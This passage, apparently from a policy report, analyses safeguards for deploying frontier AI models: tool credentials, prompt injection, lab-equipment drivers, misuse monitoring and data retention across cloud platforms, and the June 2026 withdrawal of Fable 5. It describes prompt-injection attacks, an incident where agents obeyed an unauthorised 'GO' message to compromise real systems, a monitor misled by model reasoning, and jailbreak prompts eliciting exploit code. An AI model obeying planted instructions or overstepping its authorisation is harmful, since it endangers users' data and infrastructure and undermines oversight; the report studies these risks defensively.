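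A read-only credential stops the assistant from deleting a record, but the assistant can still copy the contents to any outside address it can reach. The customer therefore has to set the assistant's credentials and permitted destinations together.

**Human approval.** Some actions are hard to undo, such as sending data outside, paying for an order or starting an instrument. OpenAI's *Rosalind* describes a workspace, still in research preview, in which a scientist checks the inputs and approves the analysis plan before the software processes sequencing files. Approving a plan works well for analysis because the scientist can discard a bad result. It gives less protection if a later step buys something, because the order details may have changed after the plan was approved. For a purchase, the approver should see the exact order, and the software should require new approval if anything in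 it changes.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A model receives both the user's instructions and the documents it retrieves as text, and it can confuse the two. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody could put a sentence in a scientific paper or a database comment telling any AI system that reads it to send its files elsewhere. The attacker doesn't need an account with the developer, so vetting customers does little to prevent this.

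OpenAI's July incident shows how much a message from an unauthorised source can influence an agent. Its models had improvised a message board for leaving notes between separate test runs. One agent had noted that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems and had paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Some other agents declined to take part. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from sources with no authority over the task.

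Both companies later measured how well their safeguards would have stopped the behaviour in these incidents:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's usual ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software | The tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by as much as a factor of 100 or more |
| Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers | Would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied closely |
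| Classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Would have blocked two of the three |
| Anthropic's monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

These results concern models that overstepped while pursuing a task, so they are only indirect evidence about planted documents. Three incidents are also very few, and an attacker can keep rewriting a document until it works. The hundredfold reduction is therefore not a reliable estimate of a customer's own protection.

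The monitor's failure is the most informative result for hidden instructions. Mythos 5 had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and that reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. Text can therefore mislead a safeguard that reads it to judge whether an action is safe, and an attacker could try to write such text deliberately. A firewall that blocks an address can't be misled in this way.

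Claims about permission can also change what a model does. When Anthropic reran parts of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. That is encouraging, but it also suggests that a false statement of permission in a retrieved document might make a model more likely to go ahead.

The application can reduce the risk by separating reading from acting. For example, one copy of the model, without tools, could read a paper and return only a few fixed fields, such as the protein's name and the temperature at which it clumps. Ordinary software would check that the temperature is a number before passing it to a second copy that can use tools. An instruction hidden in the paper would then have little chance of reaching the second copy. This works less well when the scientist needs the paper's full argument, so the application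 should also block the model's access to private files and outgoing messages while it handles untrusted text.

### A biology assistant with three connections

Suppose the biochemist's university uses a model from a cloud platform to build an assistant that helps her find and test a non-clumping version of her protein. The assistant can search a public sequence database, read the laboratory's unpublished results and prepare an order for a DNA synthesis supplier.

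| Connection | Worst plausible error | Where to enforce the limit | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sequence database | The assistant sends an unpublished sequence in a search | A checkpoint for outgoing requests | The university's IT staff |
| Private data store | It leaks results or overwrites the only copy | The store's permissions and backups | The laboratory's data manager |
| DNA supplier | It orders a dangerous sequence | The university's purchasing step, then the supplier's screening | The head of the laboratory and the supplier |

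Her query could expose the laboratory's unpublished discovery even though the database's records are public, because the assistant has to send a protein's sequence to find similar ones. The university could download a copy of the database and search it locally. If the database is too large, the checkpoint could hold any query containing a private sequence until she approves it.

For the private store, the assistant needs a credential that can read her project and nothing else. If the assistant must save results, it can write them to a new folder so that it can't overwrite the originals. The platform's permission system will enforce whatever rules it is given, so a credential that opens every project in the department would let the assistant read them all.

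Connecting the assistant to both public databases and the private store is more dangerous than either connection alone. A hidden instruction in a public record could lead the assistant to put private results into its next database query, and each step would use a connection that the university had allowed. To prevent this, the assistant could finish its public searches and lose its outside connections before it gets access to the private store.

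The DNA order needs the strictest controls because it produces physical material. The assistant could fill in the form, but its credential shouldn't allow it to submit the order or pay for it. The head of the laboratory would compare the sequence with the one the biochemist chose, and a biosafety officer would review anything unusual.

The supplier then makes its own decision. It commonly checks the customer and compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. Neither the university nor the model's developer can switch off these checks, which makes them a valuable last barrier. But the order comes from a real university with an established account, so the customer check may find nothing wrong even if the assistant made the mistake. The sequence check works best when the order resembles something already known, and may reveal less about an unfamiliar design. The university should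 confirm that its supplier screens orders, but shouldn't treat that screening as a replacement for its own review.

### Who holds the data that a tool receives?

OpenAI's Life Sciences plugin for Codex connects a model to far more sources than this imaginary assistant has. In April 2026, OpenAI said the plugin gave access to more than 50 public databases, literature sources and biology tools, for tasks such as looking up a protein's structure. Approved organisations can use the plugin with GPT-Rosalind, and anyone can use it with OpenAI's general models.

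OpenAI therefore restricts the specialised model but not the connections. That makes sense for sources already public, since hiding the plugin would mainly inconvenience honest scientists. But a customer's lawyers or security staff may not have approved sending data to every source in the plugin.

When the assistant queries an outside database, the text of the query goes to the database's operator, whose terms govern how long it keeps the query and what else it may do with it. A drug company's zero data retention agreement with the model's developer doesn't bind the operator, which may keep the query in its logs. A run of short queries about one obscure gene could show competitors which drug target the company is pursuing.

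The customer should review each tool's terms before allowing it, including any tools that a plugin adds later. With more than 50 sources, it may be easier to block them all first, then allow the few that a project needs. The tools' records also matter when someone later tries to reconstruct what the model did.

### Laboratory equipment

In an earlier OpenAI experiment on copying genes, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten reactions in each round, and human scientists carried them out and measured the results. The scientists could avoid making an unsafe mixture if they recognised the danger.

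The Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic opened to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026, can remove that manual step. Anthropic describes it as a shared way for AI agents to operate equipment such as microscopes, robotic arms and machines that dispense liquids. Each device has a driver, which is software that accepts simple "read" and "write" commands. These might be used to check a sample's temperature or change it.

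A laboratory could use this to limit access, beginning with reading alone and adding writing for one instrument at a time. The driver also produces a file for the agent that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. Users supply some of this information in ordinary language, including facts that used to exist only in paper manuals or someone's memory. If they enter the wrong weight for a robotic arm, the agent may plan an unsafe movement, so a person who knows the machine should check the file.

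The limits need to be in the driver or the machine because an agent can write a script that chains commands together, which the devices then carry out without the model considering each step. The quantum-computing company QuEra used an agent to develop a laser controller that works this way. It restored the laser to the right frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. That success rate is impressive for a laser but could be unacceptable where a failure would release an infectious sample.

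The standard also works with models from any developer, including OpenAI's models and open-source ones (Fortune, 2026). A laboratory therefore can't rely on Claude's classifiers to protect its equipment.

Limits on individual devices may not prevent dangers that arise between them. A robotic arm and a liquid dispenser could each stay within their own range and still collide, or two permitted liquids could react badly. A doctoral student at the University of Washington used the standard to coordinate an arm and a dispenser to pass plates without colliding. Somebody has to design such rules for the whole set-up, and usually only the laboratory knows which machines are next to each other.

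Anthropic says Claude's physical reasoning still requires expert oversight. When protein samples foamed during work at the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to help Claude see that the errors were physical failures rather than software bugs. An agent that mistakes foam for a bug might keep changing its code and repeating the step, using up sample each time. A laboratory could have the driver stop and call a person after a set number of failed attempts. The laboratory should also keep an emergency stop that works without the model or the network.

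## Who keeps the records, and who looks for misuse in them?

Limits on a model's tools can stop a harmful action, but they don't show who has been working towards one. To find that out, a company has to keep users' requests for a while and look for patterns in them. Responsibility for this moved between companies several times during 2026.

### Why checking one request at a time misses misuse

A safety classifier that judges each request by itself can catch a plainly dangerous question, but it does worse when someone splits a plan into ordinary-looking parts. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. A person might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. The two questions together are more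 worrying than either alone, though many honest engineers ask both.

Repetition can reveal an attack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Other attacks involve several agents. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. One AI agent assigned attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

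A stored history of requests can make an attacker much easier to detect, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is planning a break-in, that the plan takes eight requests, and that an attacker is four times as likely as an honest user to send each one. The first request raises the odds that the sender is an attacker from about 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, far too low to justify an alert. If the requests are independent evidence, each one multiplies the odds by four. All eight together multiply them by 65,536, to more than 6 to 1.

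| What the monitor sees (invented figures) | Suspicious requests | Chance that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| One request by itself | 1 | 0.04% |
| Half of the user's traffic | 4 | 2.5% |
| All of the user's traffic | 8 | 87% |

The middle row shows what happens when the attacker sends four requests through Amazon Bedrock and four through Google's Agent Platform. A monitor that raises an alert at 50% would catch the attacker if all eight requests went through one platform, but when they are split, neither platform's monitor raises an alert. Lowering the threshold to 2.5% would catch the attacker on both platforms, but about 39 of every 40 such alerts would concern honest users.

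The platforms could solve this by combining their scores without exchanging any text. As with partners' products, they would need a shared identifier for each user, and this wouldn't help much against an attacker using logins stolen from two different companies.

Spreading the requests over time has a similar effect. If the attacker sends one every two weeks and the platform deletes everything after 30 days, the monitor can see at most three of the eight at once, and the chance of catching the attacker never rises above 0.6%. Keeping text for longer would catch more slow attackers, but would also expose honest customers' text for longer.

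Security engineers ask suspicious-looking questions in clusters because that is their job, so eight such requests from one of them are much weaker evidence of misuse than the calculation suggests. Monitoring therefore needs a rough baseline of normal use for each customer, which is another reason to keep a history.

Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, interviewed in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. That history doesn't have to be the full conversation. A running score might be enough to raise an alert, although it would give an investigator very little to read.

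### Audit logs are not monitoring records

When the biochemist sends a question through her university's cloud account, she can leave several records with different owners.

| Record | What it contains | Who normally keeps it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Who used which model and who changed the settings, sometimes with the text | The customer | Finding mistakes and investigating staff |
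| Saved conversation | The text an application needs to continue a task | The developer or platform, on the customer's instruction | Convenience |
| Misuse-monitoring record | Prompts and answers | The developer, platform or customer | Finding forbidden use |
| Access log | Who opened the stored text | Whoever stores the text | Checking on the reviewers |

Turning off one kind of record-keeping doesn't turn off the others. On Bedrock, a programmer can tell some services not to save a response by setting the "store" option to false. AWS's *Data retention* warns that, with certain models, the text may still be kept for safety review in a place where the customer can't retrieve it. A hospital engineer who checks only that option could wrongly assure the legal department that nobody keeps patients' details.

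Zero data retention doesn't stop a hospital from keeping its own audit log. The hospital probably should keep one, because if it suspects someone has stolen a login, it may have no other way to find out what the thief asked.

An audit log is also useful only if someone watches the right part of it. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that Bedrock's newer service recorded its activity in Amazon's audit system under a different name from the older service. A security team whose alarms covered only the old name would have missed a colleague changing the data retention setting.

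Even zero retention has an exception for child sexual abuse material. The law requires OpenAI to report apparent cases, so it keeps flagged images for manual review. Amazon may also store and review flagged text or images on Bedrock.

### The June rule and the objections to it

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring companies to keep prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days on every platform. The rule affected business customers who previously had zero data retention. Anthropic already kept text from its consumer plans.

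By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the text. A small group of approved reviewers could open conversations that automated systems had flagged, and a log that the reviewers could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic automatically deleted the text after 30 days, except for flagged text and anything the law required it to keep.

On Bedrock, these two models accepted only the setting provider_data_share, which gave permission to share text with Anthropic. According to InfoQ, AWS warned that the data would leave its "data and security boundary".

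One German user called the change a deal breaker. Another user, who handled health data, had a contract with AWS that American law requires for sharing patient records, but had no such contract with Anthropic. Even if such a customer trusted Anthropic, it still needed a contract that might not yet exist for this route.

Chris Farris, the security researcher who had defended Bedrock's neutrality, also worried that American authorities could demand Europeans' text from Anthropic under the CLOUD Act, a US law on access to data held by American companies. They could already make such demands of Amazon, which is also American, but sharing the text with Anthropic gave them a second company to ask.

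Farris's complaint about the launch is harder to answer, because the data-sharing control went live in the same minute as the models and security teams had no advance notice. AWS had provided a way to block sharing across an organisation, but described it only in a subsection of the documentation. A company with a policy against sharing could have had no time to enforce it before an engineer tried the new model.

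In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that its retention policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still considered retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Its willingness to accept this commercial risk is some evidence that it believed the safety argument. But that argument shows only that somebody has to keep the text, not necessarily Anthropic.

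By October, AWS had changed its documentation to state that Amazon itself now kept the text, Amazon staff performed any human review, and Bedrock shared none of the text with model developers. According to Anthropic's page on the June policy, retained Bedrock data also stays with AWS. This contradicts AWS's warning at launch, so Anthropic may have revised the page later.

The change addressed the concerns of customers who objected to Anthropic receiving their text. It did not help a law firm whose rules prevented anyone outside the firm from reading its text, because Amazon's reviewers could still open flagged conversations.

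### How Bedrock decides what to store

Bedrock customers control retention through four modes. In the October documentation, AWS ranks them from the least to the most permissive:

| Mode | What the customer allows |
|---|---|
| none | No storage |
| default | The model's usual policy, which can include storage by AWS for safety checks |
| aws_review | Storage by AWS, and reading by AWS staff if the developer requires it |
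| provider_data_share | Sharing with the developer as well, although AWS does not currently share anything |

A customer can set a mode for its whole account and for individual projects within it. A project's setting overrides the account's, which overrides the model's own default. A project or account set to "inherit" has no setting of its own, so Bedrock uses the setting from the next level.

Bedrock then compares the resulting mode with what the model requires. Fable 5 requires at least aws_review, while Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, has no such requirement.

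| Project setting | Account setting | Resulting mode | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inherit | none | none | Unavailable | Available, nothing stored |
| aws_review | none | aws_review | Available, everything stored for up to 30 days | Available, nothing stored |
| none | aws_review | none | Unavailable | Available, nothing stored |
| inherit | inherit | The model's default | Unavailable | Available, nothing stored |

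The Opus column never changes because the setting only permits storage. Opus 4.8 works without retention, so AWS doesn't store its traffic even when a project allows it. The university can therefore turn on aws_review for the biochemist's project without creating a new archive of what the project sends to Opus.

As the second row shows, setting the account to none doesn't forbid retention, because anyone who can change a project's settings can override it. To forbid it, the university needs an organisation-wide rule that blocks people from choosing any other mode. AWS provides one, along with a version that allows storage but not human review. These rules only block changes to a setting, so the university should also check for projects that already have a more permissive one.

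Each setting applies in only one AWS region, so a company that configures its account in Ireland still has no setting in Virginia. If the company lets Bedrock send requests to other regions when one is busy, AWS stores the retained text in the region that processes the request. A European hospital's patient details could then be stored in a region the hospital had not chosen.

AWS's documentation was not entirely consistent. In November, AWS still told Mythos 5 customers to opt in to provider_data_share. Under the general rule that Bedrock doesn't share content with developers, opting in would not send any text to Anthropic. But AWS's detailed rules on storage and review named Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, not Mythos 5. Mythos 5 customers should ask AWS to confirm how it handles that model, particularly since the older provider_data_share mode gives AWS a permission it could use if it ever resumed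 sharing.

A different rule applies to OpenAI's models on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, again for up to 30 days, and examines it with automated systems. A few of OpenAI's open-weight models aren't covered. This rule is better for privacy because AWS never stores most conversations, but it is weaker against the attacker in the invented example. If none of the eight requests looks suspicious enough to flag, AWS stores none of them and can't examine them together later.

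### Google, Anthropic and OpenAI compared

Google's monitoring rules for Claude Mythos and Fable are in its Advanced AI Safety Addendum, under which Google logs every prompt and answer. In August, Google Cloud described these rules as stricter than those for its other models. For the other models, Google may keep prompts only if a classifier finds something suspicious, and customers with a certain type of master agreement are exempt by default.

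Google stores these logs in the region the customer chooses, but doesn't encrypt them with customer-managed keys. Authorised employees may read flagged text. In August, customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also had to let Google share their logs with Anthropic, so both companies could keep copies of the same conversation.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since designed systems that leave the text with the customer. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, after working on it with more than 100 customers.

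| | Google's addendum | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Google | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI under an option still in development |
| Who holds the keys | Google | The customer | The customer |
| Who runs the detection | Google | Amazon or Google for the versions they operate, otherwise Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who may read flagged text | Google staff | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer chooses to share it |
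| Who receives alerts | Google, which may contact the customer | The customer, with a limited alert to Anthropic | The customer, with the category and severity to OpenAI |
| Description as of | August 2026 | November 2026 | August 2026 |

Anthropic's system still requires 30 days of storage, but the text goes into the customer's own account with Amazon or Google. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, said in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that software would run occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. These scans can reveal a slow attack, but real-time classifiers still have to stop dangerous answers before the user sees them.

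When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) says this lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the relevant conversations, but not their contents. The customer's security team looks up the conversations in its own storage and reports back to Anthropic.

OpenAI's system is similar. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI receives a signal about the type of activity and uses it to decide whether to act. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal and choose whether to share the conversation. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* adds that the software discards the text after analysing it and keeps only narrow signals about any abuse it has detected. That leaves unclear whether the software would keep a record of a suspicion too weak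 to count as abuse for long enough to matter later.

Customer-held keys keep the developer's employees out of the stored text, but the monitoring software still has to read it, and the model has to read a prompt to answer it. To keep prompts private while the model is running, OpenAI is working on Private Inference, which processes text inside isolated hardware so that OpenAI can't see it. On 25 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test with a small group of customers, according to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

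### Have the new systems launched?

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta on 23 November 2026, for eligible customers only. Pogorelec reported that it worked with Anthropic's own platform, both of Amazon's versions of Claude, and Claude on Google Cloud, and that support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come.

Private Safety Processing has launched more quietly. Its rollout began in September, according to a Russian report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). By late November, OpenAI's product page listed it and Private Inference as the two parts of a package for businesses. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper in September, but doesn't appear to have published one by early December. The white paper matters because, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August, OpenAI had given few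 details about how the system worked, including how it would handle false alarms.

Some customers could use Fable without any retention while they waited for Anthropic's system. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this temporary arrangement to eligible organisations' internal business applications. Real-time classifiers still check the traffic, but nobody can run the longer analysis without stored text. Anthropic had called that analysis essential a few weeks before it announced the exemption.

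Anthropic was probably right to think that large, known companies were unlikely to plan attacks themselves. The exemption is harder to justify given the risk of stolen logins, which Anthropic gave as one reason for monitoring. On Bedrock, the exemption ends on 31 December 2026. AWS will then keep all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic from these customers for up to 30 days. A customer that wants to keep the records itself should have the new system working before the exemption ends.

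### Do customer-held records make monitoring less safe?

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised that the new system would give customers the same privacy as zero data retention and remain state of the art at preventing misuse. Both claims need some qualification.

The system protects privacy much better than sending text to another company, but less well than keeping no records. Someone who breaks into the customer's storage could find 30 days of prompts and answers, and a court could order the customer to hand them over. A bank may already keep such records and protect them well, but a small laboratory that previously stored nothing would have a new archive to look after.

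The system should be safer than ordinary zero retention, because software can look across sessions. It is less clear whether it is as safe as the June arrangement, in which reviewers outside the customer could read flagged text. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI included detection rates in its announcement, so there are no figures for comparing the two arrangements. The many customer endorsements in Anthropic's announcement are good evidence that companies wanted to control their data, but weak evidence about how many attackers the software would catch.

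The customer may be better able to check the context of an alert. Suppose one shows that the biochemist's account was used to ask about malware at three in the morning. Her university can call her, check whether she is travelling and compare the questions with her project. A reviewer at Anthropic or Amazon would see only the account and the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that many regulated companies already have staff trained and cleared to read sensitive material.

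The customer may also be able to look for misuse across platforms. If a company uses Claude on both Amazon and Google and stores all the records itself, its security team could search the two sets together, which neither cloud provider could do alone. In the invented example, the team could find all eight requests if it ran its own analysis instead of waiting for alerts.

Misuse is harder to detect when an attacker spreads the work over several customers, because each company has its own storage and can't search another's. Anthropic receives alerts from all of them and could notice that two look alike, but it may have nothing to compare if each customer's share of the traffic is too small to cause an alert. When Anthropic defended retention in September, it said that effective detection requires correlating data across time and accounts. With separate storage, this is easy within one customer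 but difficult across customers, unless the software also reports weaker signals.

The greatest loss of safety comes when the threat is inside the customer:

| Who is misusing the model | If outside reviewers can read flagged text | If only the customer can read it |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with a stolen login | They may not know what is normal for that employee | The security team can ask the employee |
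| An employee in another department | They may not know what the job involves | The security team can check with the manager |
| The person who handles the alerts | They can read the conversation independently | That person can dismiss the case |
| The organisation's leadership | They can read the conversation independently | Nobody independent can read it |

The alert that Anthropic receives is a partial safeguard. A corrupt security officer can't hide from Anthropic that the software found something, but can report that it was an authorised test, and Anthropic can't read the conversation to check. OpenAI likewise learns the category and severity of what its system finds, but sees the text only if the customer agrees to share it. An honest customer has good reason to share text that would clear its name, but a dishonest one can refuse and claim that the material is confidential, which may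 also be true.

This problem is worse in small organisations. In a company of ten people, one engineer may use the model, administer the storage and receive the alerts. That engineer could also delete the records or withdraw the software's access to the keys. Neither company's announcement explains how losing the records would affect the customer's access to the model. It would be safest for the model to stop working until the customer restored the records.

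Customers can reduce the risk by dividing these jobs. Alerts could go to a compliance officer as well as the security team, and a different person could control the keys. The storage could also prevent anyone from deleting a record before the 30 days are over. These measures protect against a single dishonest employee, but not against an organisation whose leaders want to misuse the model.

For the most dangerous models, a developer could ask for more independent review while still leaving the conversation text with the customer. For example, the customer could agree in advance that an outside auditor may read the conversations that triggered a severe alert. The auditor could work inside the customer's systems and tell the developer only whether the customer's explanation was true. A bank might accept this more readily than regular review by Anthropic's staff, because the auditor would open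 only a few conversations and could already have clearance to read them.

When a model is supplied through a partner, it is less clear who counts as the customer. If the biochemist uses a partner's research application, the partner would presumably store the text and receive the alerts. Her university, which knows her best, might never hear about them. Anthropic said in September that it was working to support such products. Until it explains how alerts will reach the right organisation, the university should ask for its contract with the partner to specify this.

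## What happens after misuse is suspected, and who can cut off access?

After an alert about suspicious use, someone still has to decide whether it is serious, find the user and block their access. On many channels, no single company can do all three. The company holding the suspicious conversation may not know who the user is, and the customer, which does know, may never have received the alert.

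### From an alert to a suspension

| Step | Who usually has the information | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment | Whoever stores the flagged text | The same company, or the customer where it receives the alerts |
| Contact | The customer, which can find the user | The platform or developer, using the address on the account |
| Restriction | The customer, which knows which login to block | The customer for one user, the platform or developer for the account |
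| Investigation | Split between all of them | Each party, but only in its own records |
| Suspension | Whoever made the assessment | Whoever runs the account: developer, platform or partner |
| Notice to authorities | Whoever saw the harm | Anyone, though the legal duty mostly falls on the developer |
| Restoration | The customer, which knows what it has repaired | Whoever suspended the access |

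Under the procedure AWS published in November 2026, if the company's systems detect a possible violation on Bedrock, it may email the address on the customer's AWS account to ask about their use of the service. AWS may suspend a customer that doesn't answer, but the procedure sets no deadline for a reply. At a university, that address might belong to the finance office or to an engineer who has left, so an innocent laboratory could lose access to its model because nobody read the message. An intruder who controls the mailbox could also reply to AWS with false reassurances.

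Google's staff may read flagged prompts and ask the customer for clarification. According to Google Cloud, as of August 2026, a customer that fails to fix the problem, or whose abuse is severe or repeated, may lose access to the Agent Platform or to Google Cloud services. A hospital that keeps its appointment system on Google Cloud could therefore lose access to that system because of one employee's prompts, though Google would presumably hesitate to go that far. AWS's procedure mentions only the loss of access to individual models or to Bedrock as a whole.

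In June, OpenAI described a wider range of responses for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. It can monitor a customer more closely, ask for information, narrow the customer's access, require the customer to fix a security or governance problem, or revoke access. It also watches for signs such as an unresolved security concern or a change in who uses the model, even though these aren't misuse in themselves. Because OpenAI approved each customer for a stated purpose, it can check whether the customer's activity still fits that purpose. For example, a series of hacking questions from a protein laboratory would stand out even if each question were harmless.

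Suspected misuse is harder to investigate when different organisations hold the records. On Bedrock, AWS holds the retained text from Fable 5 and doesn't pass it to Anthropic, while the customer's login system shows who used the credential. Neither AWS nor the customer can reconstruct the event alone, and they have limited time because the platforms normally delete unflagged text after 30 days.

When customers use a model through a partner's product, the developer may be able to block only the partner's whole account, which would cut off every customer to stop one. The partner can usually block the individual customer, so the developer has to rely on the partner to act, unless the partner itself is the problem. The August court order found that Anthropic couldn't shut down a model once it was in use on the Pentagon's systems.

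Blocking a single login before investigating makes sense, since a mistake would only inconvenience one scientist. Mistakenly suspending a whole hospital or security company could do more harm than the suspected misuse, so calling the customer first is usually worth the delay. OpenAI also has the option of requiring a customer to fix the problem, which gives the customer a way to regain access. AWS and Google tell customers how they can lose access but not what they must do to regain it.

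### The June 2026 withdrawal

Companies rarely publish details of individual suspensions, and the best-documented cut-off applied to all users. On 12 June 2026, three days after launch, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of the US export-control order. The order concerned a suspected weakness in the model rather than misuse by a customer, but the withdrawal showed how quickly access could be cut off through each channel.

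Researchers at Amazon, which sold Fable 5, found prompts that got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised its concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national could have access and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on the letter, says officials feared use by military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere.

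In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disagreed with the decision and said the letter had given no details of the concern. It later reported that all eight other models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, and Amazon, which had the original report, could have contradicted it. The result makes this bypass look like a poor reason for an emergency withdrawal, although officials may have worried more about what someone would find next.

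Anthropic received the letter at 5:21pm Eastern time. By 9:26pm, AWS was telling customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of AWS's status notice. Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* reported the same notice that day.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent a short request to Fable 5 through Anthropic's own API about once a minute. It got its last answer just before 9:58pm and an error at 9:59pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, said in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* that the technology was revoked "inside ninety minutes". That is too short if he was counting from the letter, but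 he may have counted from Anthropic's announcement.

| Channel | Who cut the access | What customers were told | Return of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic | An error suggesting Claude Opus 4.8 | From 1 July |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS, at Anthropic's request | A status notice | Working on 1 July |
| Google's Agent Platform | Not public | Nothing in the release notes | Soon after 1 July |
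| Microsoft Foundry | Not public, though Anthropic operated the model | No notice found | Soon after 1 July |
| GitHub Copilot | Not public | A note on GitHub's launch post | 1 July |

The cut-off reached partners' products, most clearly Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant. GitHub (2026) announced on 12 June that Fable 5 was suspended in every version of Copilot, including the website and phone apps, while other Claude models kept working.

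There is less evidence for Google and Microsoft. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list the arrival of Fable 5 on 9 June, but not its withdrawal or return. A team that relied on those notes would have learned of the withdrawal when its software stopped working. The State of AI, a secondary source, reported that Microsoft's products also lost access. Anthropic later promised to re-enable Fable 5 on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry, which confirms that it had been unavailable on all three.

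The other Claude models remained available everywhere. On 29 June, while Fable and Mythos were still blocked for most customers, Microsoft announced that Claude in Foundry was generally available. According to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026), the service-level commitment there came from Anthropic. A Foundry customer billed by Microsoft might therefore find that only Anthropic could resolve a complaint about an outage.

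Mythos 5, the less restricted model, returned first. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give it to a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put the number of organisations at around 100. This sequence makes sense if officials trusted a list of known customers more than they trusted classifiers facing the general public.

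The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day, after a suspension of about 18 days. GitHub (2026) announced on 1 July that it had re-enabled the model in Copilot, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that the three cloud platforms restored it after Anthropic's own services did. On the afternoon of 1 July in Japan, the cloud consultancy Classmethod got an answer from Fable 5 on Bedrock. Its *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model listed as active in five regions, up from two before the suspension. But requests that let AWS choose a region anywhere in the world failed, and Bedrock's newer interface didn't recognise the model. Customers should therefore test their own route before telling staff that a model is back.

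The service had also changed when it returned. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocked the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. A company whose tests had passed on 11 June could have got worse results on 2 July with the same software.

### What customers with running systems did

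The evidence here is mostly anecdotal. The State of AI reported that running sessions failed and that new requests went to a weaker model. In Willison's log, however, his API requests failed with a message recommending Opus 4.8. A program using the API would have switched models only if its engineers had written a fallback, and a long job could have stopped halfway.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every integration that called the two models, and to disable or reroute it until they had confirmed that access was lawful. It also told them to check model names, aliases, routing and fallbacks in both test and live systems. An alias is a general name, like the one for Daybreak Red. If an alias still pointed to Fable 5, software could start using the model again as soon as it became available, perhaps on behalf of staff who weren't allowed to use it.

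Some Bedrock customers had turned on data sharing for their whole account to use Fable 5, and the permission stayed on after the model was no longer available. InfoQ advised them to restore zero data retention.

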